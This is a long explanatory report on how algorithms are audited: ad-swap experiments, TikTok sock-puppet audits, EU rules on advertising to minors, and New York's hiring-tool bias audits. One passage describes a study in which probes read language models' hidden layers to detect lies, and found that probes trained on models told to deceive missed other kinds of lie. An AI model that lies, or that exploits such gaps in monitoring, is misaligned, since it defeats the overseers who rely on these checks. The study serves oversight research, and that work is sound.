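To try out the design, the researchers recruited 244 paid participants, who installed a browser extension. In the first week, the extension recorded every ad each participant received. In the second week, the researchers paired the participants at random and swapped all the ads within each pair. They collected over 500,000 ads, recorded views and clicks, and asked participants how interesting they found the ads and how well they felt the ads represented them.

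Participants responded better to their own ads on every measure. But they responded better to their partners' ads at the end of the study than at the midpoint, before the swap. Lam, Pandit and colleagues conclude that people got used to the new ads within a week, and that repetition may explain much of the apparent success of targeting.

This design can in principle satisfy both halves of the 2021 definition. The swap supplies a baseline because it shows how people react to ads the platform didn't choose for them. It is also an intervention, so the researchers can attribute a difference in reactions to the change in ads. The study did not measure harm, since lower interest in an ad is not much of a setback. An auditor of gambling ads could use the same procedure and measure how much money people lost.

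Such a study still identifies only a fairly general cause. Swapping ads in the browser imitates a different algorithm but doesn't show which part of the real one to repair. Such studies would also be unethical in some settings. Lam, Pandit and colleagues accept that nobody could have judges decide on bail or sentences using different algorithms just to compare the results.

Ordinary users sometimes start an audit. Priceline, a travel website, let customers name the price they would pay for a hotel room. On another site, BiddingForTravel, customers reported what they had bid and whether Priceline had accepted. They compared reports and began to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was false. If the figure was too high, people who trusted it lost money by paying too much.

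Audits that rely on users' reports can start from harms that no researcher has thought of, but they miss harms that users don't notice. The people who report a problem may not be typical users, so the number of reports is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Mozilla's RegretsReporter collects YouTube users' examples of problematic recommendations, but Mozilla can't change the recommendations to find out what produces them.

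| Design | Harm or only exposure? | What it can reveal about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Neither, without data on use | A feature that could produce harm |
| Survey of users | Harm, if people notice and report it | Possible causes only |
| Scraping | Exposure at most | Patterns that suggest a cause |
| Sock puppets | Exposure | Which traits or actions of a user change the output |
| Crowdsourced audit | Exposure, and harm if participants report real effects | The same as sock puppets, if the auditor assigns tasks at random |
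| Sociotechnical audit | Harm, if it measures something people have a stake in | Whether changing what people see changes the effect |
| Audit started by users | Harm that users have noticed | A suspicion for someone else to test |

### Combining designs

Most of these designs can satisfy only part of the definition, so an auditor will often need several. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025), in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, offer a way to plan the combination. They sort studies of digital platforms by purpose, and treat the method of collecting data as a separate choice. Their four categories can be illustrated with a video feed that may keep teenagers awake:

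- A risk-uncovering study looks for unknown harms in real use. Researchers might interview teenagers and learn that many watch until two in the morning.
- A reverse-engineering study identifies what drives the algorithm's behaviour. Sock puppets might show that finishing one video brings more like it.
- An interface design study examines whether the way a service presents things makes a risk worse. The next video might start before the viewer has decided to watch it.
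- A risk-measuring study estimates how much the algorithm contributes to the risk. Researchers might turn off automatic playback for some consenting teenagers, chosen at random, and compare how long each group sleeps.

The sleep experiment would provide most of what the 2021 definition requires: a harm, a baseline and a feature whose removal reduces the harm. It would be hard to design without the other three studies, because the researchers would not know to measure sleep or suspect automatic playback. Panigutti and colleagues likewise expect a study that measures risk to build on the others.

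### Does the definition require simulated users?

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues move from the 2021 definition to a particular method in two sentences. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An algorithmic audit assesses negative impacts on stakeholders and identifies what gives rise to them.
2. Outsiders cannot analyse or influence the inner workings of social media algorithms.
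3. Auditors must therefore study how the algorithms behave.
4. To do this, they simulate users' interactions, typically with bots or human agents, and examine the responses.

An auditor has to study this system's behaviour because the system is closed, whether or not they accept the definition in the first step. Someone who wanted to know only whether a closed system's feed was entertaining would have to do the same. If the system were open, an auditor could accept the definition and choose another method. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues identified harm to Black patients and its cause by analysing hospital records and retraining models, without simulating anyone.

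The argument therefore depends on the second step, which concerns access. That step fairly describes most university researchers' position, but not every auditor's. The Australian regulator, for example, inspected Trivago's algorithms. Panigutti and colleagues explain that, under the Digital Services Act, platforms must give compliance auditors meaningful access to algorithms and IT systems, including testing environments. The Act also gives independent researchers new rights to data. It is less clear what auditors should do with greater access. When the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) reviewed technical methods for regulators, there was still little agreement about what an inspection should involve.

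Even if the system is closed, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third. Researchers can study behaviour through donated data, surveys or an experiment like the advertising swap, in which people use the web as they normally do. The definition gives them a reason to prefer these methods in some cases, because it is about whether stakeholders are worse off, and simulated users are not stakeholders.

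In a footnote to the same paper, Solarova and colleagues also define "algorithmic auditing" as a method of "systematic querying an algorithm with inputs" and observing the outputs. If the term means this, auditors query the system by definition. But this definition covers different studies from the 2021 one. The hospital study found harm without querying a live system, whereas a researcher who queries a search engine to see how often its results change may have no interest in harm.

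The two definitions are compatible if the 2021 sentence states the purpose of an audit and the footnote gives one method of pursuing it. Solarova and colleagues probably intended this, because they recommend simulated users as a supplement to the document checks and interviews that audit firms already carry out. They also say that the method can assess only the behaviour of algorithms, not matters such as a platform's security. On this reading, simulation is one useful tool for auditors who can't inspect a platform's internal systems.

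### What access, data and compute contribute

If access determines the method, it matters how much an auditor gains from having more of it. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating auditors with a "probe", a small neural network that they trained to carry out an audit task. They then varied three resources:

- Access began with the model's output alone. The next level added the raw scores or word probabilities behind the output, and later levels added hidden layers, the intermediate results that a model calculates on the way to an answer.
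- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor.
- Compute meant the size of the probe.

They trained probes with many combinations of these resources, ran each combination 64 times, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. If two combinations match, an auditor who cannot get one resource may be able to make up for it with another.

| | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
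|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the answer to a different query? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries for each estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries for each model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts for each model |
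| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access, mainly to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, on a scale where the gap itself runs from 0 to 1. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues offer a simple explanation. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs:

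Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

The outputs already contain this information, so the main problem is having too few of them. Suppose an auditor compares yes-or-no answers for two groups, splits n queries evenly between them, and gets a "yes" about half the time in each. The standard error of the difference in "yes" rates is then about 1/√n. The 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 100 queries and about 2 with 10,000. Without a trained probe, seeing the hidden layers does little to reduce that margin.

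In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer received one query and returned the model's answer to another, as if a lender asked about a test applicant reported its decision on somebody else. The researchers measured success by the chance that a probe would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however much data and compute they had. Auditors with access to the raw score and every hidden layer averaged about 0.7, which is a large improvement but would still miss a lot of manipulation.

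For lies, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, one with 100 transcripts and that single layer scored 0.92, and one with the layer and all 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. These probes had been trained on models told to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and all the data, and more data sometimes made the result worse. An auditor who trains probes on one kind of deception may therefore miss another.

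The fairness result suggests that outsiders who can send enough queries can measure a disparity in outputs nearly as well as insiders, which is encouraging for the first half of the 2021 definition. But showing harm also requires a baseline and information about what happened to people, which neither queries nor access to hidden layers provides.

Auditors can't rely on estimates of harm from a model's outputs if the company gives them different answers from those it gives customers, and yes-or-no predictions alone won't reveal the difference. An auditor without access to the model could compare the company's answers with decisions that real customers have received.

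None of the tasks asked the auditor to find a cause, so the study offers no direct evidence about the second half of the definition. An auditor might use hidden layers to decide where to look. But on the strong reading, the auditor has to change something and observe the effect, which may require the training data, the target or permission to rerun the system. Goyal and colleagues list training data, model weights, internal documents and deployment logs as resources their method could cover in future. These may matter more for finding causes than the levels of access they tested.

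The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks were tiny, had five inputs each and were trained on artificial data, which limits how far the results apply. They also always gave the same answer to the same query, whereas a social media feed depends on everything an account has done before, so an auditor can't send it 10,000 independent queries.

### Findings that soon expire

Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) observe in *Auditing Algorithms* that outside auditors study content that keeps changing. The best evidence of how much this matters is an attempt by Mosnar and colleagues to repeat two earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok and part of a third. They spent about nine person-months on it over five months, and collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three years after the oldest audit.

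The bots ran in pairs. In most tests, both accounts appeared to be in the United States, but only one watched certain videos for longer, liked them or followed their creators. Each bot went through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart. If the two feeds diverged more than those of two identical bots, the extra action had probably influenced the recommendations.

Some of the difficulties came from the earlier researchers. One team's link to its code no longer worked, and another's code lacked essential parts, which Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct. The published descriptions left out details such as how long the bots should watch a video. In some of the earlier tests, bots watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos.

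TikTok caused other difficulties. It changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, and the old software could not handle either. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned them so quickly that the researchers gave up. They suspected that some bots attracted attention because their internet connections were not in the countries the provider had promised.

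The results had changed as well. The earlier audits had found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching was the strongest influence, especially when a bot played a video four times. The average similarity between two bots that behaved identically was also lower, at 10% compared with 35% in the earliest study.

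It is hard to say why. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, users may have uploaded different videos, or the earlier methods may have been at fault. Mosnar and colleagues found another possible reason when they requested the bots' data from TikTok under the GDPR. The records of what the bots had watched were almost complete, but most of their likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used the website instead of the phone app. When a bot "followed" a creator, the recommender may therefore have received no signal, which would make the comparison between watching and following unreliable. This is a serious problem for an auditor looking for causes, because the intervention may never have taken place.

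The choice of measure also affected how important location looked. One measure divides the number of hashtags two videos share by the number they use in total. By this measure, American accounts' feeds were 25% to 38% similar to each other, and most comparisons involving other countries gave figures about a tenth as high, which makes location look overwhelmingly important. A looser measure counts two videos as similar if any hashtag in one matches or contains a hashtag in the other. It gave 80% to 90% among the American accounts and around 65% for most of the other comparisons, which makes location look moderately important.

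Most of this replication's tests used a single pair of bots, so chance could explain some of the differences from the earlier audits. But when the researchers repeated several tests within a short time, they found no significant changes, which suggests that the method is reasonably stable over weeks. It is much less certain that a finding will still hold after a year.

Researchers can apply several of the remedies themselves. Mosnar and colleagues recommend publishing the code and the videos that the bots saw, so that others can recalculate the results and tell a change in content from a change in the algorithm. They also recommend checking afterwards that the platform registered the bots' actions, and repeating audits over time and on several platforms. Automation would make audits cheaper to repeat. Solarova and colleagues suggest running audits for weeks or months, so that researchers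 could also see whether a company's improvements last.

Making the bots more realistic is harder. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that researchers now script the bots' behaviour by hand, largely from intuition, and that it covers only a small part of what people do. They expect newer techniques, particularly model-based auditing, to help. Donated records of real use could also give the bots more plausible habits.

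Some of the other remedies would require platforms to cooperate. Mosnar and colleagues want platforms to exempt legitimate research from their bans on bots. *Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) calls existing outside methods crucial for detecting harm but difficult to generalise. Imana and colleagues found that such audits take a lot of money, effort and time. They discuss a "cooperative audit", in which the platform knows about the audit and gives the auditor special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence.

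If a platform cooperates with an audit and knows which accounts belong to the auditors, it could treat those accounts better than everyone else's. This resembles the manipulation that Goyal, Cen and Ho found impossible to detect from predictions alone. To guard against it, an auditor could run a second set of accounts without telling the platform and check whether the platform treats both sets the same.

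## Advertising to minors on TikTok: a rule kept and a harm found

Article 28(2) of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Audit firms check every year whether the largest platforms obey this ban. In December 2025, researchers who had adopted the impact-based definition used simulated teenagers to test TikTok's compliance. They found that TikTok appeared to obey the ban, but its feed still showed the simulated teenagers commercial videos that closely matched their interests.

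### What the ban covers

The ban applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, which the European Commission takes to mean under 18. "Profiling" covers, as in the GDPR, automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. Solarova and colleagues argue in their TikTok study that using data people have volunteered can be profiling, because the GDPR's definition depends on what a company does with the data and not on how it got them. Some legal scholars disagree.

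The Act defines "advertisement" more narrowly than most people would, as a message that the platform is paid specifically to promote. Suppose a cosmetics company wants a 16-year-old to see a video about its lipstick. If the company pays TikTok to show her the video, it is an advertisement, and TikTok may not use her profile to select it. If the company instead pays a popular creator to praise the lipstick, TikTok receives nothing for promoting the video, so the ban does not apply. TikTok's recommender may then choose the video for her because she watches a lot of make-up videos.

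Annabell recounts in *DSA Audits* that a committee of the European Parliament pushed to include influencer marketing explicitly in the Act's transparency rules, but legislators dropped the wording. Under Article 26(2), platforms must give creators a way to declare commercial content and show the declaration to viewers. Creators are responsible for making the declaration.

Other laws cover part of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits hidden marketing, whoever receives the money, and bans advertising that directly urges children to buy things. Annabell adds that hidden advertising could count as illegal content under the Act, or as one of the systemic risks that the largest platforms must assess. But Solarova and colleagues point out that none of these other laws specifically requires platforms to prevent such content from being delivered to minors based on profiling.

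### How audit firms tested the ban

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues compared the first compliance audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The audit firms followed a general assurance standard that relies on financial auditing techniques. To check compliance with Article 28(2), the firms had to decide what "reasonable certainty" about a user's age meant.

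| Platform | Auditor | Treatment of age |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY | Reported validating how YouTube sorts minors from adults, but published no method or accuracy figure |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Accepted the age that users state |
| TikTok | KPMG | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, and left age detection unexamined |

EY's interpretation for Facebook and Instagram makes the ban easy to satisfy. Meta, which owns both, had stopped showing advertisements to users it identified as minors. But if a 15-year-old claims to be 25, Meta can show her profiled advertisements and still comply. This interpretation has some merit because the ban depends on what the platform knows, and checking everyone's age would mean collecting more personal data. Yet a company that can infer a user's interests from her behaviour can probably infer something about her age. EY could have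 compared stated ages with independent estimates for a sample of users.

The audit firms were similarly lenient about the tools for declaring commercial content. Annabell compared eight first-round audits and found that every platform passed Article 26(2). Questioning the platform's managers or staff was the only procedure all the auditors used. Only one report gave a sample size, which was a single video. X passed although it had no disclosure label and expected creators to add hashtags such as #ad.

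#### Candour and worse verdicts

Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence reached worse verdicts. Their clearest example concerns a different duty, the duty to let users change how a recommender selects content for them. EY reported that YouTube's options influenced the recommender, but not by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the options existed and were easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender during the year, and TikTok received a worse verdict than the other platforms.

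This is weak evidence for a general pattern, because only one firm was candid and it audited only one of the platforms. TikTok may have kept worse records, and EY may have put its accuracy figures in a confidential annex. The pattern would still not be surprising, because an auditor who asks whether an option worked all year needs far more evidence than one who asks whether it exists. An auditor who lacks that evidence should not give a positive verdict, so the positive verdicts that lack published support are more worrying than KPMG's negative one.

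Another explanation for KPMG's silence on TikTok's broader duty to protect minors is guidance from an industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The guidance, described by Albert (2025) in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, advises auditors, in many cases, to withhold their opinion on any obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

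An auditor who ignores this guidance may lose the client. FTI Consulting gave X negative opinions on its management of systemic risks while the Commission was investigating. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those risks and hired BDO, a member of the industry group, for the next audit. BDO withheld its opinion wherever an investigation was open. Albert accepts that changing auditors can be legitimate and that some EU audit regimes require it, but finds X's choice conspicuous.

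#### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The second round of audits produced better verdicts, but auditors did not adopt a common way of testing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. On Article 28(2), 85% received a positive opinion and another 10% a positive opinion with comments. Several platforms had stopped advertising to minors altogether, and most faults were technical errors that occasionally let an advertisement through. KPMG also audits TikTok, so it is not a disinterested reviewer.

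Only 52% received a positive opinion on the broader duty to protect minors. Auditors still tested this duty in different ways, and for several social media platforms they again gave no opinion because of the Commission's investigations. The Commission can take a long time to reach its own conclusions. It reached a preliminary finding against TikTok in July 2026, nearly two years after KPMG first withheld its opinion. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), minors could make their accounts public, so even people without a TikTok account might see their posts.

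The Commission has also made it harder to rely on stated ages. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that a user's own declaration is no longer enough under guidelines from July 2025. The guidelines are not binding and concern the broader duty rather than the advertising ban, but an auditor who follows them could hardly accept that a stated age gives reasonable certainty. In April 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding against Meta over children under 13. SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of DSA* reports that no effective check stopped a child who entered a false birth date.

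The third round was still incomplete on 1 December 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the guidelines. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the company again refused to verify ages across its site. Auditors can therefore be strict about age, but even a perfect age check would not bring the creator's lipstick video within the advertising ban.

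### Six simulated users

In their TikTok study, Solarova and colleagues looked at commercial videos inside and outside the ban. They first reviewed about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers used only a hashtag or a discount code to indicate that a video was commercial, and TikTok had not added a label. This review helped the researchers to define three categories:

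- Formal advertisements carry a "Sponsored" or "Ad" label, which TikTok adds when someone has paid it to show the video.
- Disclosed advertisements carry a "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content" label, which the creator has switched on.
- Undisclosed advertisements have no such label but contain signs of commercial intent, such as a discount code or a product endorsement.

Only formal advertisements are "advertisements" under the Act.

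The researchers then set up pairs of automated accounts. In each pair, one user was 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, and both had the same gender and interest. The researchers chose a small age gap to prevent generational differences in taste from affecting the results. All the accounts used TikTok's website through internet connections in Germany, and TikTok could learn their ages only from the birth dates given at registration.

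On the first day, the accounts signaled their interests to TikTok. The beauty accounts, for example, searched for terms such as "skincare", watched relevant videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. Each account continued until it had watched 25 relevant videos or gone through 51 videos in total. For the next ten days, it spent an hour a day on its recommended feed, at the same time as the other account in its pair. It treated relevant videos in the same way and skipped the rest. A language model classified the videos as relevant or not.

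A second model, which could interpret images, assigned each video a category and a topic based on three of its frames. Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model's category in 90.3% of cases and the other in 88.5%. For the topic of the advertisements, agreement was 94.9% and 85.1%.

The researchers had also created a pair of accounts interested in politics, but their feeds filled with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for the model and the human checkers to label. They excluded that pair, leaving six accounts and 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising.

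| Account | Videos | Advertising, all kinds | Formal | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, aged 16 | 651 | 169 (26.0%) | 21 | 8 | 140 |
| Beauty, aged 21 | 1,088 | 246 (22.6%) | 6 | 8 | 232 |
| Fitness, aged 17 | 876 | 45 (5.1%) | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Fitness, aged 20 | 2,341 | 534 (22.8%) | 301 | 10 | 223 |
| Gaming, aged 16 | 868 | 51 (5.9%) | 7 | 5 | 39 |
| Gaming, aged 21 | 1,271 | 301 (23.7%) | 208 | 20 | 73 |

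These percentages come from the paper's table of accounts and match its video counts. The paper's text gives slightly different ones, such as 23.1% instead of 26.0% for the 16-year-old interested in beauty.

### Measuring personalisation

An account interested in fitness might see fitness advertisements simply because TikTok is full of them. Solarova and colleagues allow for this with three measures:

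- The personalisation rate is the share of an account's advertisements that match its interest.
- The baseline rate is the share of advertisements on that same topic among those shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests.
- The profiling effect is the personalisation rate minus the baseline rate, in percentage points.

The 17-year-old interested in fitness received 45 disclosed or undisclosed advertisements, of which 40 were about fitness, so the personalisation rate is 40/45, or 88.9%. The two minors with other interests received 192 such advertisements, of which 10 were about fitness, so the baseline rate is 10/192, or 5.2%. The profiling effect is 88.9 − 5.2 = 83.7 percentage points.

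| Interest | Formal, minor | Formal, adult | Disclosed and undisclosed, minor | Disclosed and undisclosed, adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | −23.8 | +16.4 | +86.3 | +60.5 |
| Fitness | No advertisements | +10.4 | +83.7 | +67.2 |
| Gaming | +33.3 | +14.4 | +93.2 | +87.3 |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok's formal advertising complies with Article 28(2). The minors received only 28 formal advertisements in total, and these showed no consistent match with their interests. The exception was the gaming account, which received seven formal advertisements, three of them about gaming. The paper's table marks this result as statistically significant, but the researchers rightly discount it because the numbers are small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better than the test they used, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

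The same small numbers also weaken the evidence of compliance. An auditor can't rule out profiling from 28 advertisements, 21 of which went to one account. The adult interested in fitness received 301 formal advertisements and the minor received none, which is clearer evidence that TikTok treats minors differently. But the Act prohibits profiling, not advertising, and in the beauty pair the minor received more formal advertisements than the adult.

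The results for disclosed and undisclosed advertisements are much clearer. Of the 237 that the minors received, 217 matched their interests. Solarova and colleagues emphasise that the profiling effects for these advertisements were five to eight times as large as for formal advertisements to adults, which the Act allows. This comparison changes both the user's age and the kind of advertisement, but the last column of the table shows that most of the difference comes from the kind of advertisement. The effects for adults were also far larger for disclosed and undisclosed advertisements than for formal ones.

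Whether minors look protected from profiling can depend on whether an audit measures the number of personalised advertisements or their share. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova and colleagues had sketched a similar audit, in which they would infer profiling unless minors received significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults, by number or by share. The minor interested in fitness received 40 disclosed and undisclosed advertisements that matched this interest, while the adult received 214, so minors look well protected by number. But matching advertisements made up 89% of the minor's total and 92% of the adult's, which suggests profiling. The TikTok study avoids this ambiguity by comparing minors with other minors.

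### Does the audit show harm?

Like other sock-puppet audits, this one measures only exposure. Solarova and colleagues cite research on real adolescents as evidence of harm. This research suggests that young people often understand that an advertisement is selling something but miss its attempt to change their attitudes. They may also trust a favourite creator almost as they would a friend, which weakens the effect of a label. Without a label, they may not realise that the video is an advertisement.

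This makes harm plausible, but the argument for particular injuries is weaker. Solarova and colleagues call the beauty account's feed a "documented harm pathway" because appearance-related commercial content is linked to poor body image in girls. One of the two works they cite for that link is a study of TikTok videos that promote anorexia, and the other presents a theoretical framework. Neither shows what two weeks of unlabelled skincare advertisements do to a 16-year-old. An auditor could find out more by asking real teenagers to donate their viewing records and answer questions about what they bought and how they felt.

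The audit also lacks a baseline for harm, since its baseline rate shows only how unusual a minor's mix of topics is. The minors saw fewer undisclosed advertisements than the adults in the same ten hours. A more useful comparison would be with a feed that doesn't use profiling, which Article 38 of the Act requires the largest platforms to offer. If a third account, also aged 16, had used that option, the researchers could have estimated how many beauty advertisements profiling added.

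The case is stronger if the auditor looks for an infringed right instead of a damaged interest. EU consumer law entitles people to know when someone is advertising to them. A real 16-year-old who watched the 140 undisclosed advertisements would have been denied that knowledge in every case the model classified correctly, even if the advertisements did not affect her. This satisfies the first half of the impact-based definition, at least as a finding about what would happen to real users. But the creators who failed to disclose the advertisements are the most obvious culprits, and they deceive adults in the same way. To show a special wrong to minors, the auditor also needs the premise that nobody should use a child's profile to choose what to sell her. Article 28(2) recognises this claim only for formal advertisements, although a moral right could extend further.

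### What causes the exposure?

Solarova and colleagues trace the exposure to a situation in which creators leave commercial videos unlabelled and TikTok recommends them to minors who have shown interest in the topic. This finding meets the weak reading of the definition's second half but not the strong one, because the researchers did not change any component of TikTok to see whether the exposure fell.

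The recommender may favour commercial videos that match a minor's interests, or it may ignore whether videos are commercial. Even if it ignores this, the account that researchers had trained it to show beauty videos would get mostly beauty advertisements if most of its feed was about beauty. Comparing the topics of the advertisements with those of the 5,749 other videos would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published results don't give topics for the other videos. Either way, TikTok is using a minor's profile to deliver commercial content, so the legal gap is real, but the remedy might differ. If the recommender favours commercial videos, engineers could remove that preference. Otherwise, they would have to add a way of recognising commercial videos.

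The researchers could test the effect of labels by posting the same commercial video twice, once with a "Paid partnership" label and once without. If minors interested in the topic received both versions equally often, better labelling alone would not reduce their exposure to such videos, although it would identify the videos as advertising.

### How far the results reach

Each interest had only one minor account and one adult account, so a quirk of a single account could affect every result in its column. The significance tests treat each advertisement as independent evidence, but a feed responds to what the account has already watched, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the effects are large and similar across the three interests, but it could explain smaller differences, such as the one between minors and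 adults interested in gaming.

Errors in the automatic labelling could exaggerate the match. The researchers told the model to treat product names as a sign of undisclosed advertising, and an ordinary gaming video may well show the name of a game. If the model mistook such videos for advertisements, the mislabelled videos would usually match the account's interest. The manual check makes a very large error unlikely, but it included at most five undisclosed advertisements from each account.

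Solarova and colleagues think their findings generalise to other topics and places. That seems too confident, because they had to exclude one of their four topics and all their data come from Germany. They acknowledge that real teenagers have several interests and that TikTok may treat older accounts differently. The accounts also used only the website, where Mosnar and colleagues had found that TikTok failed to record most likes and follows. TikTok evidently adapted the feeds to the accounts' interests anyway, but it might have done so faster in the phone app.

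The simulated minors' accounts also listed their true ages. Since TikTok knew only the stated birth dates, the adult accounts show roughly what a 16-year-old who claimed to be 20 or 21 would see. In the gaming pair, she would see about 200 additional formal advertisements over ten days, with profiling. The audit therefore can't resolve the question about "reasonable certainty" that the audit firms handled differently.

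Solarova and colleagues recommend that EU law define advertising by its commercial purpose, ban using profiling to show any of it to minors, and require platforms to find and correct missing labels. Their own model was right about 90% of the time using only public information, and they expect platforms to do better. But most videos are not advertisements, so even a small error rate could mean many false flags. If a platform wrongly flagged a tenth of the 5,749 videos in this study that were not advertisements, about 575 videos would be treated as hidden advertisements. Solarova and colleagues want repeated failures to lead to removal, so creators would need a way to appeal.

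They also want the annual compliance audits to include tests like theirs. Under current law, an audit firm that ran the same test could still give TikTok a positive opinion on Article 28(2), because most of the advertising that reached the minors falls outside the ban. The firm could report that advertising as a systemic risk to minors, which TikTok has a separate duty to assess.

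## Audits limited to fixed criteria: hiring tools and DNA software

The European ban on profiled advertising specifies what platforms may not do but leaves audit firms to decide how to test for it. New York City's law on hiring software instead prescribes the calculation that an auditor must report, but doesn't say which results would be unacceptable. A standard for software that interprets DNA evidence in American criminal cases lists topics for an audit to address but sets no minimum level of performance for the software. Researchers who studied published audits in both fields found that an audit can follow the rules and still reveal little about who could be harmed.

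### What New York requires

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation. It must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's 2023 rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the software's score and an interview equal weight can therefore fall outside the law.

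Employers may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is on their website. They must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for disparate impact by sex and by race or ethnicity. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules still leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

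The required test is the impact ratio, which divides a category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. An invented example shows why the combinations matter.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
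| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |

The software selected 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women, so the ratio by sex is 1. The ratio by race is also 1. An auditor who stopped there would miss that Black women and white men were selected only two-thirds as often as the other applicants.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of people in a category who score above the median of the whole sample.

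US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York's law sets no threshold. The city's guidance confirms that employers need not take any specific action after a bad result, although they must still obey anti-discrimination laws. An employer who skips the audit faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of using the tool counts as a separate violation.

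### What an impact ratio leaves out

The selection rate covers all applicants, qualified or not. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group is qualified. The software identifies qualified men fairly well but does no better than chance with women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 190 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 250 | 100 of 250 |
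| Selection rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 60 | 150 |

The ratio is perfect, yet the software rejects two and a half times as many qualified women as qualified men. The ratio can also be misleadingly low when the software rejects no qualified applicants. If 400 of the men and 250 of the women were qualified, and the software selected exactly those people, the women's ratio would be 0.63. The ratio is practical, though, because employers can easily count applicants but seldom know which of the people they rejected were qualified.

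The scoring rate is also unrealistic, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). Employers choose their own cutoffs, and few interview exactly the top half. If two groups of 500 applicants each have 250 people above the median, the ratio of their scoring rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 80 of them come from one group, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25.

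The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. A New York auditor could calculate every required ratio for that software without detecting the age bias.

Finally, a ratio of 0.67 could result from the training data, the cutoff or a real difference between the applicants, and an auditor can't tell which from the ratio alone. Because the ratio only compares groups of applicants with each other, the auditor also can't use it to establish that the software left anyone worse off than human recruiters would have. Under the impact-based definition, a low ratio is evidence that the software may be infringing a right to equal treatment, but the auditor would still have to establish the infringement and find its cause.

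### How many employers published audits

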